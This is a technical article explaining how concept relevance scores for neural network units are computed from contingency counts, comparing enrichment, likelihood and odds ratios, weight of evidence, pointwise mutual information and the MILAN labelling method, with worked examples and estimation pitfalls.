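# Information-theoretic measures of concept relevance and their estimation pitfalls

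## Concepts, units and the counts behind a relevance score

A concept relevance score measures how strongly a human-readable property, such as "asks a question" or "mentions a disease", is associated with some part of a neural network or with the network's output. The scores are used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers often find a component that responds to some inputs and not to others, and they want to name it and measure how well the name fits. For this they use ratios of probabilities, pointwise mutual information and information gain, which come from probability and information theory. These measures have different formulas and produce different rankings, but all of them can be calculated from the same four counts.

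In a typical case, an analyst feeds 100,000 passages of text to a language model and records one number from inside the model for each passage. The number is zero for 99,800 passages and positive for the other 200. The analyst reads those 200 and finds that most contain a question, some describe someone concealing information from a user, and three contain the same rare surname. The analyst then wants to know which of these properties the number tracks, and how closely.

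### Concepts and units

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and they specify each concept with a description in ordinary language. These descriptions can be broad or very narrow. Their examples from US congressional speeches include "Postal Service or postal reform" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

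A description still leaves open what sort of thing the concept is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trace the vagueness to an old divide in philosophy between the Platonic view that a concept exists independently of its instances and the class-nominalist view that it is the set of things it applies to. They take the set view because analysts in practice find and check interpretations by looking at examples. But if the only three passages with the rare surname are also the only three about a certain lawsuit, then "has this surname" and "is about this lawsuit" are the same set, and no score built on counts can separate them.

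*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input and can have a meaning of its own. Neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and the outputs of probes are all units. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the network's internal state.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because single neurons often fire on several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them hard to name. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first, meaning the list of numbers *h* that one layer produces for an input. An encoder turns *h* into a usually much longer list *z* of latents, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. In one common version, training lowers the quantity

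‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the left-hand term measures the reconstruction error and the other, with weight λ, grows with the total size of the latents. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latents for each input. The hope is that a whole corpus touches many concepts but a single sentence only a few, so that each latent may come to stand for one. Nothing in the formula mentions concepts, though. It covers reconstruction and sparsity, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat the recovery of any particular structure as a separate matter that needs its own test.

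*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 65,536 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That is too many to name by hand. In the basic automatic method, as Peng and colleagues describe it, researchers show a language model some texts on which a latent is high and some on which it is low, then ask what the texts with high values share.

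Researchers disagree about whether SAE latents are the right units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that ordinary neurons are sparse and easy to describe. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A relevance score can be calculated the same way for latents and neurons, because it needs only one number per input.

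### Three meanings of relevance

Researchers use "relevance" for three relations. The first is an association between a concept and a unit, where the unit fires more often or less often on passages that have the concept. The second is an association between a concept and the model's output. The third is a causal effect, where changing the concept changes the output.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) measure the association between a concept and a model's output without looking inside the model. Their standard example is an image classifier that answers "zebra" or "not zebra", with "stripes" as the concept. One measure is the average presence of stripes among the images that the classifier calls zebras. They interpret this as how necessary stripes are to the answer. Another is the average answer among images with stripes,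 which they interpret as how sufficient stripes are. They code presence as +1 and absence as −1, so a value of 0.6 on the necessity measure means that 80 per cent of the images called zebras have stripes.

An association of this kind can exist without any effect. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, imagine a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, in which 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black, and a model that looks at nothing but colour. The model gives its "white" answer for 90 per cent of the cats and 10 per cent of the dogs, so "cat" goes closely with the output. Swap a white cat for a white dog and the output stays where it was. The measure that registers this is the causal concept effect,

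E[*f*(*x*) | do(*c* = 1)] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*c* = 0)]

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output, E stands for the average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept instead of waiting for it to occur. For "cat" in this example it is zero.

An experimenter can also intervene on the unit. Hoang and colleagues delete one latent from the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and record how the scores for each possible next token change. What a unit contributes to the output can look quite different from what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The machine-written account of what makes that neuron fire does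 not mention the name.

Counting can establish the two associations, and the same kind of table works for both, with "the model gives this answer" replacing "the unit fires". Showing an effect requires an experiment, so Lamsiyah and colleagues grade latents firing together, on its own, as weak evidence for a claim about mechanism.

### From passages to four counts

To fill in a table, the analyst needs a probe dataset, a collection of inputs with recorded values for both the unit and the concept. It may be a slice of the model's training or validation data, or a set assembled for the purpose. The choice of dataset can affect how a unit is interpreted. Oikarinen and colleagues cite an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, in which neurons that looked interpretable from the inputs that activated them most strongly on one dataset seemed to do something completely different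 on another.

Each input then needs a label for the concept, and labels come from several places:

- **People.** Raters mark whether the concept is present, and the analyst typically counts it as present if at least half of them agree.
- **An existing labelled dataset.** Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, a tool that scores neurons against concepts by mutual information, use hospital emergency records, where the diagnostic codes already serve as concepts.
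- **Another model.** A language model reads every passage and answers yes or no.
- **Generated inputs.** A model writes passages to order, and the prompt doubles as the label. The passages that serve as contrast may contain the concept too, in which case they count wrongly as absent.

Human labels cost money, so many studies have raters label only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. In the running example, raters would label the 200 passages on which the unit fires and none of the other 99,800. The analyst would learn that 80 per cent of the 200 contain a question, but not how common questions are in the rest.

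The unit's value must also be converted to a yes or no. An SAE latent usually counts as firing if its value is above zero, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) extends this rule to longer texts by including every latent that is active anywhere in the text. Neurons are seldom exactly zero, so analysts count only a top fraction of values as firing. With a cut at the top 5 per cent, the unit would fire on 5,000 of the 100,000 passages, and every count below would be different.

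Here are the counts for the unit that fires on 200 passages. Concept A is "conceals information from a user", concept B is "asks a question", and concept D is the rare surname.

| Concept A: conceals information | Present | Absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit fires | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Unit does not fire | 30 | 99,770 | 99,800 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

| Concept B: asks a question | Present | Absent | Total |
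|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit fires | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unit does not fire | 19,840 | 79,960 | 99,800 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

| Concept D: rare surname | Present | Absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit fires | 3 | 197 | 200 |
| Unit does not fire | 0 | 99,800 | 99,800 |
| Total | 3 | 99,997 | 100,000 |

The top-left cell is the support count, which is 20 for A, 160 for B and 3 for D. The tables can overlap, since a passage with the surname may also contain a question.

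### Probabilities, entropy and bits

Dividing these counts gives three kinds of probability. A joint probability is the chance that two things happen together. The unit fires and concept A (concealing information) is present on 20 of 100,000 passages, so the joint probability is 0.0002. A marginal probability is the chance of one thing regardless of the other, and it uses the totals in the table's margin. Concept A is present in 50 of the 100,000 passages, so P(A) is 0.0005. A conditional probability uses only one row or column. The unit fires on 200 passages, and 20 of those have concept A, so P(A | unit fires) is 0.1.

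If the unit and the concept were independent, their joint probability would equal the product of the two marginals. For concept A, that product is 0.002 × 0.0005, or an expected 0.1 passages in 100,000, but the table shows 20. Most relevance scores measure this gap in some way.

The ranking of these units reverses depending on which conditional probability is used. When the unit fires, the probability that the concept is present is 0.8 for B, 0.1 for A and 0.015 for D. When the concept is present, the probability that the unit fires is 1 for D, 0.4 for A and 0.008 for B. Zhang and colleagues treat finding a unit for a given concept and finding a concept for a given unit as separate tasks, and show that the answers can differ. In their illustration, one neuron fires on every tiger but also fires on cars.

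The names for these quantities can mislead because they differ between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues call P(concept | unit fires) "recall" because they treat the unit's firing as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it. Other papers call the same number "precision" because they treat the concept as the truth and the unit's firing as the prediction.

Information theory adds a measure of uncertainty, entropy. For a yes-or-no property with probability *p* it is

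H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Whether a random passage asks a question (*p* = 0.2) carries 0.72 bits. Whether it conceals information carries only 0.006 bits, since anyone who always guesses "no" will be right 99.95 per cent of the time. Entropy ignores which way the odds lean. Among the 200 passages on which the unit fires, the probability of a question is 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the entropy is again 0.72 bits.

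The tables alone do not determine which concept the unit is "about". B accounts for most of the unit's firings, but the unit misses more than 99 per cent of the questions. The unit fires every time D occurs, but D accounts for only 3 of its 200 firings. A lies between B and D on both counts. The answer depends on the score used, because each score weights these facts differently.

### True probabilities and estimates

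Every figure so far is an observed frequency. A true probability belongs to the whole source of the passages, such as all the text the model might process, which nobody can observe directly. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation by defining each measure as an average over a distribution, then estimating it from *n* examples drawn from that distribution. An estimate that uses observed frequencies in place of true probabilities is called a plug-in estimate.

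How far a relevance score can be trusted depends on the counts behind it. If the passages are a random sample, the estimated share that ask a question, 0.2, has a standard error of about 0.001, so a fresh sample would give nearly the same value. But the estimate that the unit always fires on the surname is based on only three passages. A unit that fires on half of such passages would still fire on all three one time in eight.

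Adding more passages does not reduce the error from wrong labels, which affects rare concepts most. Suppose a language model labels the passages and wrongly marks concealment in one in a thousand of those that have none. Even this excellent error rate adds about 100 false cases to the 50 real ones.

Knauer and colleagues found that a large share of their narrower diagnostic codes applied to very few patient records, some to just one, and they dropped every concept with a prevalence below 100. Applied to the passages here, the same rule would drop both the surname and concealment.

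## Probability ratios and the weight of evidence

The unit and concept A (concealing information from a user) have an enrichment ratio of 200, which means they coincide 200 times as often as they would if they were independent. The likelihood ratio and the odds ratio also express how much more often something happens than under a baseline, but each uses a different baseline.

### Three ratios from one table

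The enrichment ratio has two equivalent forms:

P(concept | unit fires) / P(concept) = P(unit fires | concept) / P(unit fires)

For A, the left-hand side is 0.1 / 0.0005 and the right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.002, and both equal 200. The ratio is 4 for B (asking a question) and 500 for D (the rare surname). The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information.

An enrichment of 200 means that a passage on which the unit fires is 200 times as likely as an average passage to conceal information. But 180 of the 200 firings are on passages that conceal nothing, so the name "concealment" would be wrong for nine firings in ten. The name "question" would be right for eight in ten, although its enrichment is only 4. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, enrichment cannot exceed 1 / P(concept), which is 5 for B. It also cannot exceed 1 / P(unit fires), which is 500 here, and the surname reaches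 that limit.

The likelihood ratio compares passages that have the concept with passages that lack it:

P(unit fires | concept present) / P(unit fires | concept absent)

The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.0018, or about 222, for A and 0.008 / 0.0005, or 16, for B. When a concept is rare, nearly all passages lack it, so the likelihood ratio and the enrichment ratio are nearly equal. When a concept is common, the passages containing it make up a sizable part of the enrichment ratio's baseline, which lowers that ratio to 4 for B.

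The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds ratio divides the odds of firing when the concept is present by the odds of firing when it is absent. In the table of counts, this is the product of the two cells where unit and concept agree, divided by the product of the two where they disagree. For A it is (20 × 99,770) / (180 × 30), or about 370. The odds ratio is larger than the likelihood ratio of 222 because it also accounts for how often the unit is silent. Silence is 0.6 times as likely on a passage that conceals information as on one that does not, and dividing 222 by 0.6 gives 370.

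| | A: conceals information | B: asks a question | D: rare surname |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of firings with the concept | 10% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Enrichment ratio | 200 | 4 | 500 |
| Likelihood ratio | 222 | 16 | 508 |
| Odds ratio | 370 | 16.1 | infinite |

The value is infinite because the unit is active whenever the surname appears, so one cell is zero. All the figures for D come from three passages.

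The sampling method also affects the ratios differently. If an analyst builds a balanced test set from the 50 passages that conceal information and 50 random others, P(A) becomes 0.5, so the enrichment ratio cannot exceed 2 however good the unit is. The likelihood ratio should stay near 222, apart from sampling error, because it uses a separate frequency for each group. If raters instead label all 200 passages on which the unit fires and a random sample of the rest, the analyst can estimate the odds ratio directly from the labels, but must reweight the sample to the true proportions to estimate the other two ratios.

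*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks SAE latents in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct by how much more often they fire on reasoning text than on other text. It adds 0.01 to both frequencies so that a tiny denominator cannot produce an enormous ratio. (The same addition would cut A's ratio from 222 to 35 and B's from 16 to 1.7.) Of the 100 latents with the highest ratios, 96 responded at least in part to particular tokens, and only four depended on context. A high likelihood ratio does not by itself show that a latent detects reasoning, since these latents separated the two kinds of text largely by vocabulary.

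### Necessity and sufficiency

The enrichment ratio comes out the same whether the analyst starts from the unit or from the concept, so it hides any difference between the two directions. The necessity and sufficiency measures of Feng and colleagues keep the directions apart. Both measures follow from three axioms:

- **Linearity.** The measure is a sum of contributions, one per example, and each depends on that example alone.
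- **Recursivity.** Splitting an example into two with the same concept label and the same answer, and dividing its probability between them, changes nothing.
- **Similarity.** An example contributes more when the concept and the answer agree.

Together these give a probability-weighted average of agreement. Necessity is this average conditioned on the class, using only examples where the model answers yes, and sufficiency is the average conditioned on the concept.

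The same measures apply to the unit if its firing replaces the model's answer. On their scale from −1 to +1, the surname scores +1 for sufficiency and −0.97 for necessity, because the unit always fires on the surname but most of its firing is on other things. Questions score +0.6 for necessity and −0.98 for sufficiency. Concealment is negative on both, at −0.8 and −0.2.

Neither measure has a baseline. In a corpus of English text, "is written in English" would score close to +1 for necessity with every unit, while its enrichment ratio would be close to 1, correctly showing no association. Their symmetric version, which averages agreement over all examples, has a worse problem with rare concepts. It gives concealment 0.996, but a unit that fired on 200 passages and missed all 50 cases of concealment would still score 0.995, because unit and concept would both be absent from almost every passage.

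Feng and colleagues checked the two directions on ResNet-18, an image classifier. When the model predicted a particular cat species, the concept "cat family" scored high on necessity and "wolf" scored low, as they should. They also used the measures to compare a logistic regression and a random forest, both 87 per cent accurate. In predicting "cat", the forest gave more weight to tails, torsos and legs, while the regression gave more weight to eyes.

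They connect necessity to an established method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which represents a concept as a direction inside the network and measures how much moving in that direction raises a class's score. The proof covers a continuous version of TCAV at the last layer, under a strict condition. To guarantee that the two measures agree within 0.1, the classifier may predict the class only when the cosine similarity between an input's representation and the class's weight vector is at least 0.99875.

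"Necessary" here means only that the concept is usually present when the answer is yes. Other researchers use the word only for the result of an experiment. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions from time series, defines a set of segments as necessary to the extent that removing it changes the prediction, considering only cases where those segments alone would have preserved the prediction. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests necessity and sufficiency by editing a concept's component inside a vision-language model, and uses a plain grey image as the control.

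Even when measured by experiment, necessity and sufficiency can rank features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the three features that a language model cites in explaining an answer, ranking them once by necessity and once by sufficiency. Across models, the average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in an advisor recommendation task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in a prompt monitoring task. It therefore helps to report both properties, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, does under the names precision and recall.

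### From Bayes' rule to the weight of evidence

The likelihood ratio is also the factor by which an observation should change someone's odds on a hypothesis. Let H be the hypothesis that a passage conceals information, and E the observation that the unit fires. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(E) and leaves

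P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The odds of concealment start at 1 to 1,999. The unit's firing multiplies them by 222, giving odds of 1 to 9, which correspond to the probability of 0.1 in the table.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". In bits, the log-odds of concealment rise by 7.80, from −10.97 to −3.17, and those of a question rise by 4, from −2 to +2. The firing is much stronger evidence of concealment than of a question, but a question remains far more probable.

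Alan Turing used the method for codebreaking in 1941 and called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. He measured its logarithm in bans (base 10) and in decibans, or tenths of a ban. I. J. Good considered a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, to be roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can detect. The firing adds 23.5 decibans of evidence for concealment and 12 for a question.

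Good argues for this measure from the properties a weight of evidence should have. The weight should depend only on the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The final probability of the hypothesis should depend only on this weight and the initial probability. Weights should also add up as evidence arrives. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets all these conditions, leaving only the unit of measurement to choose.

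He rejects the enrichment ratio, P(H | E) / P(H), and its logarithm as measures of support. He starts with the difference, P(H | E) − P(H). A rise of 1/4 can take a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 or from 3/4 to certainty, which are very different amounts of support, and from 0.9 it would give an impossible 1.15. The ratio has the same problem. An enrichment of 4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4 for a concept found in one passage in a thousand, 16 for one found in a fifth of passages, and infinity for one found in a quarter.

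Good's objection is conclusive for someone judging whether a particular passage has the concept. For an analyst who wants to describe what a unit fires on, however, the weight of evidence can be as misleading as enrichment. On a common verbal scale, used in the tutorial discussed below, a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100 is "strong" and one above 100 is "decisive". By that scale, the unit's firing is decisive evidence of concealment, even though nine in ten of its firings involve no concealment.

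### Explanations built on weights of evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used the weight of evidence to explain a classifier's individual predictions. They began with research suggesting that people explain by contrast, as when a doctor gives reasons why an illness is flu and not a cold. The weight of evidence suits this kind of explanation because the alternative in the denominator can be any rival hypothesis, not only the negation of H.

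When there are many possible classes, a user learns little from one contrast between the predicted class and all the rest. Their method works in steps, each of which divides the remaining classes in two, keeps the group that contains the prediction and shows why the evidence favours that group. In their medical example, the explanation first contrasts viral with bacterial diseases, and then flu with the other viral diseases. Where no natural division exists, an algorithm looks for a roughly even split that the evidence strongly supports, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

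The method also combines related symptoms or neighbouring pixels and gives each group one weight, because a separate weight for each of several thousand inputs would be unreadable. At every step the user sees the initial log odds and the weight of each group, which together add up to the final log odds. Showing the initial odds separately is meant to counter the base rate fallacy, people's tendency to ignore how common something is.

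The weights require the probability of the inputs given each class, which most classifiers do not calculate. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions to estimate it. They say that this is hard for images and other complex data, and that it limits where the method can apply.

After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, ten machine-learning practitioners used the tool to answer questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. Seven struggled with prior class probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. They could still answer later questions that depended on the priors, perhaps because the tool displayed the class probabilities. Seven of the ten answered accurately in the part that called for step-by-step explanations. Some participants confused a negative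 weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

The study was too small for statistical analysis and did not compare the tool with another method. It gives some reason to think that practitioners can use weights of evidence after training, but less reason to think that displaying base rates stops people from neglecting them.

Later tools apply the same measure to other kinds of evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, find human-readable concepts in images of skin lesions and show how much each counts for or against a diagnosis the user selects. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) adds the weights of all the features and picks the hypothesis with the largest total, but only when the hypotheses are equally probable at the start. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of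 Evidence (WoE)*, explain a guess about an agent's goal by pointing to the single observation with the highest weight. In the puzzle game Sokoban, their explanations matched human ones in over 73 per cent of scenarios. Picking one observation also avoids a difficulty that arises whenever weights are added.

### When the evidence overlaps

Weights from different observations add up if the observations are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other face multiplies them by 4/5. The throws do not affect one another, so their weights add up.

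There is no such guarantee for units in a network. Suppose a second latent fires on exactly the same 200 passages as the first. Each carries 7.80 bits of evidence for concealment. An analyst who sees both fire and adds the weights gets 15.59 bits, which raises the odds from 1:1,999 to about 25:1, a probability of 96 per cent. The true probability is still 10 per cent, because only 20 of the 200 passages involve concealment. A third copy would raise the calculated probability to 99.98 per cent.

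The formula that holds in general, which Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives for any two pieces of evidence, is

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

where W(H : E) is the weight of evidence for H from E, and the last term is the weight of the second piece once the first is known. For the duplicate latent this term is zero. If instead the latents fired together on 150 passages, 18 of them concealing information, the second latent would add about 0.3 bits and raise the probability from 10 to 12 per cent.

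An analyst can check for this problem by counting the passages on which both latents fire. If the latents were independent in the way the simple sum requires, there would be only about eight such passages, nearly all of which would conceal information. A count of 150 or 200 shows that the sum is wrong.

Odds ratios multiply under the same condition as likelihood ratios. Multiplying enrichment ratios requires the units to be independent both when the concept is present and across all passages. Two units that track the same concept usually fail the second requirement because they tend to fire together. For concealment, multiplying the initial probability of 0.0005 by 200 twice gives 20, which is not a valid probability.

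Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use the general formula when they can. When estimating every conditional term is impractical, as it often is, they make the "naive Bayes" assumption that the features are independent within each class. They made this assumption for both the classifier and the estimator when testing how accurately the weights can be estimated, so the test does not show how much error would result if the features were dependent.

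In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) explain why a naive Bayes classifier labeled a breast tissue sample malignant. Radius and area counted slightly against malignancy, while concavity and compactness counted strongly for it. But the area of a roughly round cell follows almost entirely from its radius, so the classifier counted the information they share twice. The explanation is faithful to the classifier, which does add both weights, but it overstates the evidence about the tissue.

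In the general formula, the order of the pieces of evidence changes how much credit each one gets, but not the total. With the duplicate latents, whichever comes first gets 7.80 bits and the other gets none. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing the order from a known structure among the features, or else ordering them at random or by the size of their weights.

### Prediction difference

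Another group of methods measures how the model's own log odds change when a feature is missing. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced this approach, called prediction difference analysis, in 2008. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to deep networks. For a class *c*, an input **x** and a feature *i*, the score is

log₂ odds(*c* | **x**) − log₂ odds(*c* | **x** without *i*)

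If a classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 with a patch of stripes visible and 0.8 with the patch hidden, the odds fall from 9 to 4 and the patch scores 1.17 bits. A negative score means hiding the feature makes the model more confident. Since a network needs a complete input, the method replaces the hidden feature with sampled values and averages the resulting predictions. This score therefore requires rerunning the model on altered inputs, whereas the ratios above come from counts.

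Zintgraf and colleagues hide square patches of an image because they expected a network to be robust to the loss of one pixel. Hiding even one pixel had a measurable effect, but larger patches gave results that were easier to interpret. They also apply the method to hidden units, measuring how one unit's activation changes when another is unknown.

Their images show how much the alternatives matter. In a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The evidence for all three looked similar in the layer just before the output, where each class is scored separately. At the output, where the probabilities of all classes must sum to one, the ears distinguished the three.

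If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another and the sampling is accurate, the prediction difference equals the weight of evidence from feature *i* given all the other features. This is equivalent to placing each feature last in turn in the general formula. The method avoids double-counting, but it undercounts evidence that features share. Suppose a model uses both duplicate latents and correctly gives concealment a probability of 10 per cent when they fire. Hiding either one leaves the probability at 10 per cent, because the other supplies the same information. Each latent therefore scores zero, although together they carry 7.80 bits.

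Zintgraf and colleagues accept this effect for pixels. With their preferred sampling, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the class and its neighbours do not already predict its value. Such a zero could seriously mislead someone asking whether a model uses a concept at all. *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, which describes a software package that includes the 2008 method, acknowledges that the method "might miss explanations expressed redundantly in the model". The package also offers a slower method that samples from all subsets of the features and so sometimes hides both copies at once.

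## Pointwise mutual information and its weighted forms

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the enrichment ratio:

PMI = log₂ [ P(concept, unit fires) / (P(concept) × P(unit fires)) ]

PMI is zero when the concept and the unit are independent and negative when they coincide less often than they would if independent. In the running example, it is 7.6 bits for A (concealing information), 2 bits for B (asking a question) and 9.0 bits for D (the rare surname). Taking a logarithm does not change how the concepts rank, so PMI has the same weaknesses as the ratio when used to name units.

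PMI is "pointwise" because it scores a single pair of events. Each of the other pairs in the same table has its own PMI. For example, the PMI between the unit being inactive and concealment being present is −0.7 bits. The average PMI of all four pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information between the unit and the concept.

Robert Fano defined pointwise mutual information in 1961 and called it "mutual information". In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, Church and Hanks (1990) brought it to the study of language as an inexpensive way to find words that go together. They counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words in news agency text. "Doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7 bits and "doctor" followed by "with" scored 0.96. As a very rough rule, they found pairs above 3 bits interesting and pairs below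 that mostly not.

### Why rare concepts score higher

One published table gives the pointwise mutual information between "drink" and its objects, calculated from about 4.1 million subject-verb-object triples. "Martinis" scores 12.6 bits, "champagne" 10.9, "beer" 9.9 and "water" 7.2. Yet "water" occurs as the object of "drink" 43 times and "martinis" only three times.

The verb "drink" occurs 660 times, so the highest score any of its objects could get is 12.6 bits. Martinis reach it because they never appear as the object of another verb. Water scores lower, although it is the more common drink, because it appears as an object about 1,800 times, mostly of other verbs.

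The PMI score for "martinis" should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, three occurrences are too few for a stable estimate, a problem that more text would solve. Church and Hanks adopt a rule of ignoring pairs seen five times or fewer, although the table of drinks includes some of these pairs. Second, PMI has a higher maximum for rare events, and more text would not change that.

The enrichment ratio's two limits carry over, so PMI cannot exceed −log₂ P(concept) or −log₂ P(unit fires). In the example corpus, a perfect question detector, which fires on every question and nothing else, would score only 2.3 bits, while a perfect concealment detector would score 11.0 bits. The actual unit is mostly wrong about concealment but still scores more than three times as high as the perfect question detector.

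This remains true when every probability is known exactly. If the example's counts gave the true probabilities for all the text the model will ever process, the surname would still score 9.0 bits and rank first. Even if the three passages were misleading and the unit actually fired on only half of all passages with the surname, the score would fall by one bit, to 8.0, which is still above the score for concealment.

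PMI's bias toward rare events can be useful. *Association measures for collocation extraction* (2024) compared 16 measures for finding habitual word combinations, using online dictionaries as the standard, and found PMI among the measures that work better on low-frequency combinations. A dictionary editor may well want to find such combinations. The bias is more of a concern when naming a unit, because the top-scoring name can cover only 3 in 200 of the unit's firings.

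### MILAN: choosing a description by PMI

Counting requires a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used PMI to choose among free-text descriptions instead. Their method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), labels a neuron in a vision network with the description *d* that maximises

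log p(*d* | *E*) − log p(*d*)

Here *E* is a set of image regions that strongly activate the neuron. The first term uses the probability that a person would describe those regions with *d*, and the second uses the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron. One neuron in the paper fires on grass near animals but not on other grass. "Grass" would accurately describe its images, but people would also use that word for many other neurons, so the second term lowers its score.

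Most possible descriptions occur in no dataset, so their frequencies cannot be counted. MILAN estimates both probabilities with trained models:

1. For each neuron, it takes the 15 images with the highest activation and marks the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile.
2. Crowdworkers summarised such sets of regions in one sentence each. The dataset covers about 20,000 units from seven vision models, with three descriptions per unit.
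3. A captioning model, adapted to take 15 marked images instead of a single whole one, learns p(*d* | *E*) from these descriptions.
4. A small language model learns p(*d*) from the text of the descriptions alone.
5. A beam search builds descriptions word by word, keeping the 50 candidates that the captioning model rates most probable. MILAN then reranks those 50 by the PMI score.

The full PMI formula tended to produce disfluent text. The probability of a description is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its PMI is a sum with one term per word. A word like "the" is about as probable in one description as in another and adds almost nothing, while an unusual word that suits the images adds a lot. Maximizing this sum therefore drops the function words that make a phrase grammatical.

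Hernandez and colleagues took their remedy from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, who reranked image captions by mutual information to make them less generic. The remedy is a weight λ on the second term:

weighted PMI = log p(*d* | *E*) − λ log p(*d*)

With λ = 0, this score gives the captioning model's own ranking, and with λ = 1 it gives the PMI ranking. MILAN uses λ = 0.2. If one description is a thousand times rarer than another, full PMI boosts it relative to the other by a factor of a thousand, while a weight of 0.2 boosts it by a factor of about four. Restricting the choice to 50 probable candidates also protects fluency, but it excludes precise descriptions to which the captioning model assigns low probability before they can be reranked.

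Hernandez and colleagues tested the method by training it on all the networks but one and labelling the neurons of the one left out. They compared its labels with people's descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to measure how similar two texts are. The last column shows the agreement among the people.

| Network and training data | Captioning model alone | With weighted PMI | Between people |
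|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet, Places | .30 | .31 | .17 |

The reranking improved scores on all four networks, by .01 to .08. Every experiment used a weight of 0.2, so these gains are evidence for that mild correction but provide little evidence about full PMI. Network Dissection, an older method that picks one label from a fixed list, scored between .21 and .25.

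MILAN's labels agree with people's descriptions more closely than those descriptions agree with each other, but this does not make them better descriptions, because a short, ordinary phrase can be moderately close to what several people wrote. Across the tests of generalisation, MILAN's labels averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's descriptions, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. Some labels were still vague in the way PMI should discourage, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that a person had described as "sea life".

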